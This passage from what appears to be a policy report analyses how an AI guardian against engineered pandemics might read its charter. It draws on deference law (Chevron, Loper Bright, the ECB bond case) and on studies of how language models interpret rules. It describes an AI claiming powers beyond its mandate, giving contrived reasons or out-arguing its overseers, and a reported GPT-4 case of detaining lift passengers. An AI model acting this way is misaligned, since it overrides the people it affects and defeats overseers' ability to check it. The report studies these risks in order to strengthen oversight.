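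The survey didn't ask whether the babysitter should have phoned the parents first, a question that has little to do with the meaning of "fun". Parents who would have been delighted by the trip might still be terrified to come home early to an empty house, and a phone call would have taken a minute. The babysitter wouldn't need to phone about ice cream. Whether to ask depends on how large the act is, how hard it is to undo, and how easily the agent can reach the principal. The typo experiment fits this, since people were less willing to act on the same evidence when the stakes were higher.

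### Act B

Act B, the compulsory monitoring software, rests on the original charter's general clause, "such other measures as in its judgment are necessary".

Going by the babysitter result alone, ordinary readers might well say that those words cover act B, because the words are broad and the software serves the charter's purpose. But unlike the parent's instruction, the charter first names a specific power, to inspect and block DNA orders. Tobia and colleagues point to earlier studies in which ordinary people narrowed a general word that followed a list. If a sign bans "cars, trucks, or other vehicles" from a park, readers tend to think of motor vehicles and assume that bicycles are allowed. Ordinary readers might therefore narrow the charter's general clause much as the justices narrowed the one in the eviction case, although the phrase "in its judgment" makes that harder.

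Act B also affects outsiders. The babysitter spent the parent's money on the parent's children, but the guardian would give orders to laboratories that never hired it. A closer comparison would be a babysitter who made the neighbours open their swimming pool, and it is hard to believe that 92% of people would accept that.

The system cannot easily find out what its principal wanted, because a charter has many authors. Some governments may have signed because they hoped the general clause would cover measures like act B, and others because they assumed it would not. If the system relied on the one goal they all put in writing, preventing a release, it would conclude that they wanted anything that lowered the risk.

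Whether the system should ask first is a much easier question. It should, even if it is certain that the words cover act B and that the overseers would approve. Installing software in every laboratory would take months, so waiting three days for the overseers would add little delay, and the software would be hard to remove once laboratories depended on it.

This exposes a weakness in the redrafted charter. Clause 7 tells the system to ask "where this charter is unclear". Most people in the survey had no trouble fitting a surprising act into a broad instruction, and higher stakes did not make a rule look less clear to them. A system that read its charter the same way could take a drastic step without noticing anything unclear. The redraft avoids most of this danger because clause 2 lists the system's powers and says that it has no others. A charter that kept a general clause would need a duty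 to ask that depends on the act, for example:

> The system shall ask the overseers and wait for their answer before it takes any measure of a kind this charter does not name, or any measure it could not fully reverse within 14 days.

The system would still have to judge what it can reverse, and it might be wrong. But the overseers could check that judgment after the 14 days, whereas they could never check whether the charter had seemed unclear to the system.

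## Who should decide what the mandate means?

When people disagree about what a mandate covers, someone has to decide which reading prevails. A court can interpret the law itself, or it can practise deference, which means accepting an agency's reading in place of its own. The original charter seems to choose deference, because it lets the guardian take such other measures "as in its judgment are necessary". American judges have disagreed for eighty years about how much weight to give such judgments.

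### From Skidmore to Loper Bright

In *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), workers at a Texas meat-packing plant wanted overtime pay for staying there several nights a week in case of fire. The federal official in charge of wage law had published his view of when waiting counts as work. The Supreme Court held that such a view could have "power to persuade, if lacking power to control". Judges did not have to follow it, but they should give it more weight if the official had studied the question thoroughly, reasoned well and stayed consistent over time.

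*Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) went much further. The Clean Air Act required permits for new "stationary sources" of pollution in areas with dirty air. The EPA let states treat a whole plant as one source, so a company could add a polluting machine without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere in the plant. The Supreme Court upheld this using a two-step test. A judge first asked whether Congress had clearly answered the precise question. If so, that answer was final. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any permissible reading the agency offered, even if the judge preferred another or the agency had changed its position. Justice Stevens, who wrote the opinion, reportedly admitted during the deliberations that "when I get so confused, I go with the agency" (Caputo, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, 2026).

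In *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the Chevron test to an agency's view of its own jurisdiction. Congress had told local governments to decide applications for mobile phone masts within a reasonable time, which the FCC interpreted as 90 days for adding equipment to an existing mast and 150 days for a new one. Two Texas cities argued that Congress had given the FCC no power to interpret this part of the law. Justice Scalia held that judges should defer to the agency on that question too. Chief Justice Roberts dissented, arguing that a court must itself decide whether an agency has authority over a subject before deferring to the agency's interpretation.

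Eleven years later, the U.S. Supreme Court overruled Chevron in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), with Roberts writing for the majority. Federal law lets fisheries officials put observers on fishing boats and names three groups that must pay for them. Atlantic herring boats are not in those groups, but the officials made them pay up to $710 a day, which the officials estimated could cut an owner's annual returns by up to 20%. A lower court found the law less than clear and deferred to the officials. Roberts held that the Administrative Procedure Act tells courts to decide all relevant questions of law, so they may not defer to an agency merely because a statute is ambiguous. He added that deference is perhaps least appropriate when the question is how far an agency's own power extends. The Court sent the case back without deciding who should pay for the observers.

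Congress can still leave a judgment to an agency, either by letting it define a term or by using a flexible word such as "reasonable". Roberts's examples include a water pollution law that applies whenever, "in the judgment of" the EPA's head, a discharge would interfere with water quality. The court then decides how far the delegated power reaches and checks that the agency reasoned properly within it. Agencies also keep a good deal of latitude on facts and policy, and courts still give their legal views the weight that *Skidmore* allowed. The change may therefore be smaller than it sounds, since a judge who once called a statute ambiguous can sometimes find that Congress left the choice to the agency. But the judge now has to find that grant in the statute and cannot presume it from unclear drafting.

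### The arguments over deference

The most familiar argument for deferring to agencies is their expertise. Justice Kagan, dissenting in *Loper Bright*, recalled that Congress had once ordered officials to restore the "natural quiet" of the Grand Canyon, which aircraft had disturbed. She thought people who knew the park and the flights could decide better than judges how much noise was compatible with natural quiet, and for how many hours a day. Agencies also answer to an elected President, whereas federal judges serve for life. An agency can settle a question for the whole country at once and revise its answer when conditions change, while judges in different regions may disagree for years.

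Roberts replied that judges handle technical laws all the time, with help from the parties and the agency. He saw little value in a uniform reading that was wrong. He thought most ambiguities are accidents of drafting, so they don't show that Congress chose the agency to interpret the law. He also complained that nobody had worked out how unclear a statute must be before courts defer to the agency, so judges might differ widely in how often they found ambiguity.

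The most important objection for a guardian is that no one should judge the extent of their own power. Scalia answered this in *City of Arlington*. He argued that an agency acts ultra vires whenever it does something Congress has not allowed, whether or not the mistake concerns its jurisdiction, so a clever lawyer could relabel almost any dispute as jurisdictional. In his view, judges protect the public by strictly enforcing clear limits. He was right that jurisdictional questions are hard to separate from others, but strict enforcement works only where Congress has written a clear limit, and an agency that wants more power will look for unclear ones.

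### When the agent knows far more than the reviewer

The arguments from expertise and speed both get stronger if the agent is a guardian AI. Overseers who cannot follow the evidence about a new pathogen could do great harm by replacing the system's opinion with their own.

The argument from accountability barely applies to a guardian. Voters can punish a President for what an agency does, and in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) the Supreme Court strengthened that accountability by overruling a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect the heads of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal. Nobody elects a guardian, and its overseers may find it difficult to replace.

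Expertise in pathogens does not tell anyone what the charter's drafters agreed to. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 doubtful cases arise about the charter's reach, and that in 60 of them the charter does not grant the disputed power. An AI system that maximises its goal and settles every doubt in favour of acting would be right in 40 cases. Overseers who read the charter only moderately well might be right in 70. Teaching the system more biology would not raise its score, because its errors come from its goal, which always leads it to claim the power.

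The overseers can't fully separate questions of law, which they would decide, from questions of fact, which they would leave to the system. The charter covers only pathogens able to kill more than a million people, so whether the system may block an order depends on whether the DNA sequence could form part of such a pathogen, which is a question of biology. If the overseers accept whatever the system reports about biology, they let it decide much of the scope of its own power.

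Under *Skidmore*, the reviewer listens to the expert and then decides. This works because sound arguments usually persuade better than unsound ones. An agent that argues much better than its reviewers might persuade them whether or not it was right, so its persuasiveness would be weak evidence that its reading was sound. Consistency is the one *Skidmore* factor they could still check without special knowledge. They could compare the system's readings of the charter over time and ask, for example, why it read a phrase narrowly in March and broadly in June.

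### Two courts and a central bank

American judges agree that the Supreme Court has the final say on federal statutes. But in a case about an expert body with a narrow mandate, European courts disagreed about which of them should decide.

The European Central Bank (ECB) sets monetary policy for the countries that use the euro, and its main task is to keep prices stable. National governments are responsible for broader economic policy. In 2015, with inflation close to zero, the bank began buying government bonds to raise it. The programme came to about €2.2 trillion, according to *German Constitutional Court Undermines ECB Policy and Criticizes CJEU Judgment* (2020), an analysis from the Polish research institute PISM. Several Germans, including two well-known politicians, complained that the bank had strayed into economic policy and that Germany's government and parliament had failed to object.

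The German Federal Constitutional Court asked the EU's Court of Justice for its opinion. In *Weiss* (2018) the EU judges upheld the programme, applying a European form of deference. They reasoned that the bank has to make technical choices and uncertain forecasts, so a court should step in only if the bank has made an obvious error.

The German Federal Constitutional Court refused to follow the EU court's ruling, as it explains in *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020). It found that the German government and parliament had violated the complainants' rights by not challenging the European Central Bank. In the judges' view, the bank had never shown that it had weighed its inflation target against the side effects of its purchases, for example on savers and house prices. They called the EU court's review "not comprehensible" and held that the EU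 judges had themselves acted ultra vires, or beyond their powers. The German judges feared that a bank with wide discretion and little court oversight could keep enlarging its own powers.

The German court's remedy was much milder than its language. Tosato (2022), in *The Decision of the German Constitutional Court*, stresses that the judges never finally held the programme unlawful. They mainly wanted the ECB to give adequate reasons, and they ordered Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, to stop buying after three months if it did not. The ECB (2020) answered the same day that it would do "everything necessary within its mandate" to raise inflation. Three days later, the EU court restated that only it could rule that an EU institution had broken EU law.

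The bank continued its purchases throughout the dispute. Its governing council discussed the side effects in June 2020 and let the Bundesbank pass documents, some of them confidential, to Berlin. In July the German parliament voted that the bank's explanation was good enough. In 2021 the Constitutional Court turned down a request to enforce its judgment further. That June the European Commission began legal proceedings against Germany, and it dropped them in December after the German government promised to respect the EU court's authority.

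Politicians settled the quarrel, and neither court gave up its claim to the last word. A bank can operate under that uncertainty. A guardian whose mandate had two rival interpreters would be more worrying, because it could follow whichever allowed it more.

### Checking reasons when nobody can check results

The German judges asked whether the bank had considered what it should have, without claiming to know the right level of bond purchases themselves. Courts usually review experts' decisions this way. The Caputo article traces the American version of this approach to railway regulation. By 1913 judges had largely stopped second-guessing the rates that an expert commission set, and looked instead at whether it had enough evidence and had treated the parties fairly.

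The leading modern example is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). Safety officials had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts, then dropped the requirement because carmakers planned to install belts that passengers could detach. The Supreme Court overturned that decision because the officials had not considered requiring airbags alone. The justices did not need to know how well airbags work to see that the officials had overlooked an obvious option.

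This kind of review relies heavily on outsiders. An agency that wants a new rule normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and answer the serious ones, so companies and campaigners with their own experts find the flaws. Caputo's 2025 paper on delegating AI governance recommends that AI decision-makers also be required to invite comments from people and answer them. He sees this process as a source of both local knowledge and legitimacy.

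The procedure is slow and laborious. The 2026 article describes how the EPA took three years to change one number in its standard for fine soot, processing 700,000 comments and writing a 200-page introduction. Agencies write such documents partly to survive lawsuits, and the result can be harder to understand than the decision itself. A guardian, by contrast, could produce ten thousand pages of reasons in minutes with almost no effort, but the overseers would have to read them.

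### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

American courts judge an agency on the explanation it gave at the time, so its lawyers cannot invent a better one later. But reviewing that explanation protects nobody if the agency made its decision for other reasons.

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Secretary of Commerce wanted the census to ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it. The Supreme Court found the explanation contrived and blocked the question. The explanation sounded legitimate, and the judges could tell it was contrived only because they had the internal documents.

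People also give false reasons in good faith. Caputo cites a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when explaining their choice.

An AI system can likewise give a plausible explanation unrelated to its decision, or cite evidence that does not exist. The danger is worse with a maximiser. Its real reason for blocking a DNA order, installing software in every laboratory or closing the AI project is always that the act lowers the risk. If the overseers rejected that reason, it would have an incentive to offer whichever one they would accept.

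Caputo hopes that researchers could inspect machines more closely than officials can be inspected, by monitoring a system's written reasoning or examining its internal computations. In his later article, he concedes that current techniques give only limited insight into large models. He also suggests a more modest check, testing a stated reason against the system's behaviour in similar cases. Suppose the guardian says that it blocked an order because of the sequence. The overseers could submit a harmless sequence under the same customer's name. If the guardian blocks that order too, the sequence was not the whole reason. This test does not depend on how well the system writes, as reading an explanation does, although a system that recognised the test could still pass it dishonestly.

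### Deferring to an audit

Caputo's 2026 article bases a legal standard, "deference to audit", on checks of this kind. The standard is for human agencies that use AI. Federal agencies had reported 3,611 uses of AI by spring 2026, including 445 with a high impact on people. Each agency would keep a dossier on every important system, recording its data, tests, known failures and later changes. If an independent auditor confirmed that the agency had met the standard, judges would presume that the technical part of its decision was reasonable, but challengers could still win by finding a specific flaw. An update that materially changed a system's decisions would count as a change in the rule itself, and the agency would have to give notice of it.

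Requiring an audit is better than deferring to expertise, because the agency has to earn trust by letting someone test its system. Judges can tell whether the audit took place, and auditors can tell how often the system makes mistakes, so each question goes to people who can answer it.

Caputo acknowledges that the scheme will work only if the resources needed to check a system fall relative to what the system does. Otherwise, the dossier will just be another layer of paperwork. He expects AI auditors to help, since they could examine every decision, while human auditors can examine only a sample. If AI systems audited a guardian, however, its overseers would still need some reason to trust the auditing systems.

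Audits also suit some decisions much better than others. A system that handles disability claims makes thousands of similar decisions, and many of its errors are eventually discovered. Act A, blocking a suspicious DNA order, is a little like that, since laboratories could examine the blocked sequences and count the dangerous ones. Act C, closing an AI project because of a ten-year forecast, happens once. If no pandemic follows, nobody will know whether the closure prevented one, so a good record on blocked orders would not justify deference on closures.

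When a choice depends on values, Caputo thinks AI should set out the trade-offs and leave the decision to democratic institutions, even where the science is clear. Act C is plainly such a choice, since it requires weighing the project's benefits against a small and distant risk.

### "In its judgment"

Under Chevron, the charter's drafters would not have needed the words "in its judgment", because any ambiguity would already have favoured the guardian. Courts no longer defer by default, but drafters can still grant that discretion expressly. The charter's words closely match the water pollution law that Roberts used as an example of a valid delegation, so the end of Chevron does not help the overseers.

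The charter lets the guardian judge whether a measure is "necessary", but it does not say that the guardian may judge what counts as a "measure", and a court would keep that question for itself. The eviction ban is a close precedent. The public health statute also let officials judge what was necessary, and the ban still failed because it was the wrong kind of measure. On this reading, the overseers decide whether the charter allows measures such as compulsory software and closing projects, and the guardian decides only whether an allowed measure is needed.

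That still leaves the meaning of "necessary", which the system could read as "lowers the risk". The overseers would have to insist that the word's meaning is a question of law, and that a measure is not necessary merely because it helps. A short clause would avoid the argument:

> The overseers alone decide what this charter means. The system may rely on a finding of fact only if it has given the overseers a way to test that finding.

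The second sentence would have a drawback in an emergency, since some true findings are hard to test quickly. The charter could allow a brief block on a DNA order during testing, like the 14-day block in the redrafted charter. That redraft already drops "in its judgment" and requires the system to hand over the suspicious sequence, which outside laboratories can examine independently.

However, the redraft refers every unclear point to "the overseers" without saying what happens if they disagree. It sets majorities for granting new powers but not for interpreting existing ones. A group of rival governments could easily split over whether the charter already allowed some measure, as the German and EU judges split over the bond purchases, and the system could then choose between two answers. The drafters should name a single body to interpret the charter and provide that, if its members are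 evenly divided, the system does not have the disputed power.

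## Would an AI trained on legal reasoning read a catastrophe mandate narrowly?

A body that interprets the charter can rule only on questions brought to it. The guardian would have to interpret the charter every time it considered acting, and most of those interpretations would never be disputed. The guardian's designers might hope that a system trained on legal reasoning would read its powers as narrowly as a strict court reads an agency's. Experiments so far give this hope little support. In the one closest to the question, five language models mostly read broad rules broadly when they weren't told how to read them. Other experiments found that a model's reading can change with the wording of the question or the skill of an advocate.

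### Four kinds of legal training

The phrase "trained on legal reasoning" could describe four different things:

- Exposure: the text a model learned from includes statutes, judgments and legal scholarship.
- Written principles: developers write a list of rules and use it during training to correct the model's answers.
- An instruction: somebody tells the finished model to apply a particular canon of construction when it reads a rule.
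- Reward: trainers score narrow readings above broad ones and adjust the model until it favours them.

Almost every large language model has some exposure to law, because developers train on vast amounts of public text. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) compares the way a model uses its training text to the way a judge finds a pattern in past cases and extends it to a new one. But a pattern can often be extended in more than one way, and legal theorists disagree about how to choose. Ronald Dworkin wanted judges to find the reading that fits past cases and shows them in their best moral light. Cass Sunstein describes judges who reason by analogy from case to case and often agree on a result without agreeing on a theory.

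Neither approach reliably produces narrow readings. Dworkin's approach could lead from the charter's words to a principle of protecting life, which would support act C, the closure of an unrelated AI project. It could also lead to a principle that people should govern themselves, which would condemn act C. A system that reasoned by analogy could compare act B, the compulsory monitoring software, with the eviction ban that the Supreme Court struck down or with the hospital vaccine rule that it upheld.

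The best-known use of written principles is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced in 2022. A model answers a question, a copy of it criticises the answer against a randomly chosen principle, and the model revises the answer. Anthropic then trains the model on the revisions. In a second stage, a model judges which of two answers better fits a random principle, and those judgments become the reward for further training. No one decides what the principles mean, and He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the judging model might read "harm" as only physical in one case and as including damage to someone's reputation in the next, so that both readings would shape the trained model.

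Researchers who want to use law more deliberately call their field legal alignment. Kolt and colleagues divide it into three parts. The first is making AI systems comply with the content of the law. The second is borrowing legal methods of interpretation, so that a system has a disciplined way to apply its rules to unforeseen situations. The third is using legal structures as models for trust and cooperation, as this report does with the law on government agencies.

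Legal alignment does not settle how broadly an AI system should read its mandate. Kolt and colleagues deliberately avoid choosing between theories of law, and they list the interpretive method among the decisions designers must make. The options include textualism and its rival, purposivism, which reads words in light of the lawmaker's aims. A developer could follow the whole programme and still build a system that reads "such other measures" as a purposivist would.

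### Fifty-six rules and five models

He and colleagues tested how models read rules without guidance. They took 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023 and turned each into a command, such as "Your response must minimize existential risks for humanity." They then took 5,000 real ChatGPT conversations from a public collection and had five open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judge them. Each model saw one rule and one conversation at a time and had to answer yes or no to whether the AI's reply complied with the rule.

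The researchers also adapted 12 interpretive strategies from *Reading Law*, a handbook of canons by Justice Scalia and Bryan Garner. Under Narrow, the judge must apply the words exactly as written, using their dictionary meanings and not guessing at purpose. Under Broad, it must serve the rule's purpose even if that means departing from the literal text. The other ten are individual canons, such as Omitted Case, which treats whatever the text does not cover as outside the rule, and General Terms, which gives general words their full breadth.

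To find a model's default leaning, the researchers asked for its verdict once with no strategy, once with Narrow and once with Broad. They kept only the conversations in which Narrow and Broad produced opposite verdicts, and checked which of the two the unguided verdict matched. A model that always matched Broad would score +1, and one that always matched Narrow would score −1. As an invented example, if the two strategies conflict in 10 conversations out of 100 and the unguided verdict matches Broad in 8 of those 10, the score is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6.

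All five models favoured broad readings on average, some more strongly than others. The preference varied by rule, and most models gave a narrow reading to a rule about being ethical and avoiding toxicity. But on the rule about minimising existential risks, which is the closest of the 56 to a guardian's mandate, the broad reading dominated entirely in all five.

The comparison with the other strategies supports the same conclusion. The models' unguided verdicts tended to be closest to those under strategies such as General Terms and Broad, and furthest from those under strategies such as Omitted Case and Narrow. Omitted Case is the canon a guardian would most need, and it is nearly the same as the grant test that courts apply to agencies.

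### What the broad leaning measures

These results are weaker evidence about a guardian than they first appear, because none of the 56 rules grants a power. They only set requirements for a model's replies. Suppose a user asks for a soup recipe, and a rule requires replies to minimise existential risks. A literal judge might say the recipe breaks the rule because it does nothing to minimise those risks, while a judge who considers the rule's purpose would see no danger and accept it. If most of the conflicts were like this, reading the rules broadly just meant accepting more replies.

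Still, a model using the Broad strategy interprets a rule by what a reasonable designer would have wanted it to achieve. Reading the charter this way quickly leads the model to permit any measure that lowers the risk. Reading by purpose may be dangerous when a model is deciding what it is allowed to do, even though it may be harmless in a task like grading recipes.

The experiment has other limits. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have released several generations since. The conversations were ordinary chat, and the judges had to answer yes or no, so they could not call a rule unclear. The score also leaves out every conversation in which the two strategies agreed, so a strong leaning may affect only a few verdicts. He and colleagues add that they chose their 12 strategies ad hoc.

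### Telling a model how to read

The researchers were mainly interested in disagreement, which they measured with Shannon entropy. If a share p of the judges says yes, the entropy of their verdicts is

D = −[p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)].

If all five judges agree, D is 0. If four say yes and one says no, p is 0.8 and D is about 0.72. A split of three to two gives about 0.97, close to the maximum of 1. The researchers averaged D across all conversations for each rule.

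Without guidance, at least one judge differed from the others in more than half of the conversations for 20 of the 56 rules. The researchers then gave all the judges the same strategy for the five most disputed rules. The table shows the average entropy over the 5,000 conversations.

| The reply must... | No strategy | Narrow | Broad | Best of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| recognise a right to equality and fair treatment | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
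| indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| demonstrate flexibility and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| minimise unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| demonstrate caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

An instruction usually helped, but no strategy was best for every rule. The Narrow strategy increased agreement among the judges on human control but made almost no difference on caution.

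These figures measure how much the judges agree, not how broadly they read the charter. If five judges gave the same answer about whether the charter covers act B, their entropy would be 0 whether that answer was yes or no. A drafter who chose the canon that produced the most agreement might therefore choose one that leads to broad readings.

A further test held the judge fixed and changed the interpretive strategy. For one of the Qwen models, the choice of strategy mattered most for the rule about existential risks, where the entropy across strategies reached 0.54. For the rule against giving specific medical advice, it reached only 0.04. The result fits the case for listing a guardian's powers, since the choice of canon has little effect on how a specific rule is read. Under a general duty to prevent catastrophe, whoever chooses the canon largely decides what the guardian may do.

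### Letting software rewrite the rules

He and colleagues also had a small model rewrite five disputed rules. One judge read every version under all 12 strategies, and the software favoured versions that reduced the disagreement. One method prompted the small model for better wording. Another used reinforcement learning, with part of the reward for staying close to the original text.

Small changes of wording removed most of the disagreement. When the rule "minimize overall threats to humanity" became "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", its entropy fell from 0.41 to 0.03. For a similar rule about long-term risks, it fell from 0.34 to 0.02. But the new wording did not make the rule narrower, because a guardian that had to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks" would have at least as much discretion as before.

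Seven people checked whether the rewritten rules kept their original meaning. They mostly rejected the simple prompting method, which had turned the rule about long-term risks into a demand that every reply include an original song or rhyme promoting safety. They much preferred another version of the same rule, which replaced "must minimize long-term risks for humanity" with "must not increase the long-term risks for humanity". It averaged 0.71 on a scale from −1 (meaning changed) to +1 (meaning preserved).

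That judgment is reasonable for a chatbot's replies. For a guardian, the two versions are opposites, because a system can satisfy the second by doing nothing but can never finish the first, however much it does. Ordinary readers might approve a change from either version to the other, so anyone who used such software to polish a charter would need reviewers who had thought about maximisers.

### A lift in a lockdown

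An older example shows how a duty to prevent harm can turn into a power. In 2024, He and colleagues asked GPT-4 to act as a robot operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being "or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". A passenger had told the robot that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. A couple who seemed unaware of this then got in and insisted on going to the lobby.

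GPT-4 chose to close the doors and stay where it was. When the researchers wrote that eight hours had passed and the couple were shouting for help, it kept the doors shut. When they wrote that another eight hours had passed and one passenger was crying, it still kept the doors shut but now proposed alerting the building's management. It eventually let the couple out, on the ground that holding them longer would do more harm than good.

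None of the three laws gives a robot the power to detain anyone. GPT-4 derived that power from the duty to prevent harm, relying on one passenger's report, although the story already included police enforcing the lockdown. It justified both starting and ending the detention by weighing harms, so the couple's freedom depended entirely on its estimates. This was a single conversation with a model that developers have long since surpassed, and the list of options did not include asking anyone. It illustrates the mechanism but provides little evidence of how common such answers are now.

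### How stable are the readings?

An AI guardian's mandate is narrow only if the AI reads its charter narrowly every time. Several studies have tested how consistently models interpret legal texts.

One group of tests began with an American appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, who asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance dispute. He reasoned that models learn from so much everyday English that they can predict how ordinary people use words. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 138 short insurance disputes on which other researchers had polled more than 1,300 Americans. The study put each dispute to 15 models in nine phrasings, such as "is John covered?" and "do you disagree that John is covered?"

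The models gave the same answer to all nine phrasings in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute. Three models answered the plain yes-or-no question identically for every dispute. GPT-4 did best. Its answers to the plain question could predict the majority view of the people polled 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing that the policy pays.

This study found no general tendency towards broad readings. When asked the plain question, GPT-4 found cover in 77 disputes and the human majority in 84. In individual cases, though, GPT-4 could be far more generous than people. One home policy covered sudden flows of water from an internal source. A sculptor claimed on it after her bathtub, which she had filled with paint, cracked and leaked. Only 17% of people thought the policy covered this, while GPT-4 strongly favoured cover.

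Most of these models were small or had received little training after the initial stage, so current systems may be more consistent. But the danger that Purushothama and colleagues call prompt shopping would remain wherever wording still matters. A lawyer can rephrase a question until the model gives the answer the client wants, and a maximiser could likewise rephrase questions about its own charter until it got the reading it wanted.

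Newer models have a different weakness. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on a simplified set of 57 rules from the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. Each model judged whether 500 conversations broke each rule, once seeing only that rule and once seeing all 57. For 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the model, the verdicts changed by a statistically significant amount, and almost every change was towards leniency.

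In one conversation, a user asked whether a ten-year-old could safely take melatonin to sleep, and an AI replied that it was generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this reply broke a rule against regulated advice when it saw that rule alone, but found no violations when it saw all 57 rules. The models contradicted the verdicts they had given on each rule alone in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when they saw two rules together, and in 40% to 80% when they saw all 57.

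Some of this may be good interpretation, since lawyers also read a clause together with the clauses around it, and a rule such as "be concise" should sometimes give way to another rule. But one of the rules forbade a model to pursue objectives it was not given, which is nearly a ban on mission creep, and all six models were less likely to find that rule broken when they saw it among the others. In the redrafted charter, a model that reads rules this way might balance the ban on closing laboratories against the duty to help prevent a release, although the drafters meant the ban to be absolute.

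Making the models go through the rules one by one before reaching a verdict reduced contradictions in three models and increased them in two. Liao and colleagues got better results by training one model so that its verdicts on the full set agreed with its separate verdicts. They note that training it in the other direction would have been equally valid, so although consistency training can make a model settle on one reading, the trainers still have to choose that reading.

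Advocates can also change a model's reading. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested this on 15 American, English and Irish appeals on which the real judges had split. Four models of differing skill wrote arguments for both sides of every case, and 20 set-ups of other and similar models then decided between them. Sides were assigned at random, so a judge that considered only the merits would have let each advocate win about half the time. The better advocate typically won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

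A judge should respond to good arguments, so some of this effect is healthy, and the researchers chose hard cases on purpose. They also warn that a judge that seems hard to persuade may be unable to tell a good argument from a bad one. But overseers who used an AI judge to check the guardian's legal claims would be pitting it against a highly skilled advocate. Every advocate in the experiment could also argue either side, which is what a legal education teaches. A guardian with more legal training could write a better defence of act B.

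The most encouraging result comes from Eric Posner and Shivam Saran's *Judge AI* (2025), which repeated with GPT-4o an experiment in which 31 American federal judges had decided an invented appeal in a war crimes case. The experimenters varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. The human judges responded to sympathy and hardly at all to precedent. GPT-4o did the reverse, and changing its instructions did not make it behave like the human judges. Posner and Saran called it a formalist, meaning a judge who applies the legal rules regardless of whom they help.

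Formalism would be useful in a guardian AI, because there will always be a sympathetic argument for widening its powers to save lives. But a formalist follows a broad precedent as faithfully as a narrow one. GPT-4o's behaviour was also observed in only one case, which had clear precedents, whereas a new charter has none.

Rules with no settled meaning pose a separate problem. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes how a model often picks one of a term's several legitimate meanings and presents it as the answer. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts" and used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of reviewing each book by hand. A person who interprets such a term can usually explain the choice to someone with the authority to reverse it, but there is often no such procedure for a model's answer.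 This is another reason not to rely on a clause that tells a guardian to ask when its charter is unclear.

### Canons come in pairs

Training on legal reasoning might not make an AI read a catastrophe mandate narrowly, because legal reasoning is not always narrow. A model that learned only from the many strict rulings in agency law might well learn restraint. But a model trained on the whole of the law would also learn from cases in which courts upheld sweeping powers because the legislature had wanted an effective agency.

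Karl Llewellyn, an American law professor, made the classic argument against expecting canons to settle such cases. In a 1950 article he set out 28 pairs of opposing canons as thrust and parry, and courts had accepted both canons in each pair. Three of these pairs bear directly on the charter's clause allowing "such other measures as in its judgment are necessary".

| Canon that would narrow the clause | Its opposite |
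|---|---|
| A statute cannot go beyond its text. | Courts may go beyond the text to carry out the statute's purpose. |
| Listing one thing excludes others. | The things listed may be only examples. |
| General words after a list cover only things of the same kind. | General words must have some effect, and this canon cannot make a law narrower than its makers intended. |

Using the left-hand column, a lawyer would confine the clause to measures like inspecting and blocking DNA orders, so act B would fail. The lawyer could instead use the right-hand column to argue that act B passes, because blocking orders was only an example, "such other measures" must add something to it, and the drafters wanted to prevent pandemics. Even the handbook that He and colleagues used, which two committed textualists wrote, contains both the Narrow and Broad strategies.

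Scalia replied to Llewellyn that most of the paired canons do not really conflict. He argued that a canon is one piece of evidence about meaning and gives way to stronger evidence, so the parries only show that no canon is absolute. This is a fair answer for judges, who can weigh evidence, explain the result and face an appeal. It does not help predict how a guardian will read its mandate, because the reading depends on how much weight each piece of evidence gets, and in a maximiser the goal would determine that.

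Rewarding agreement with the Supreme Court would not avoid the problem. The AI would learn to strike down the eviction ban and uphold the hospital vaccine rule, but it would still have to guess which of the two act B resembled. It might also learn to vary its reading with the president's party, since the justices' votes have often followed that pattern.

### Choosing the narrow reading

If the overseers want a narrow reader, they will have to write the choice down and then train and test for it. The charter could include a rule of interpretation such as this one:

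> The system shall treat any power this charter does not name as withheld, even if the power would serve the charter's purpose. If two rules of interpretation conflict, the system shall follow the one that leaves it with less power.

The second sentence settles in advance which of Llewellyn's paired canons applies. It refers to power because an instruction to read every clause narrowly would narrow the charter's limits as well as its grants of power. The redrafted charter forbids the system to "close, take over or disable" a laboratory. On a narrow reading of "disable", the system could delay a laboratory's work for months without breaking the ban.

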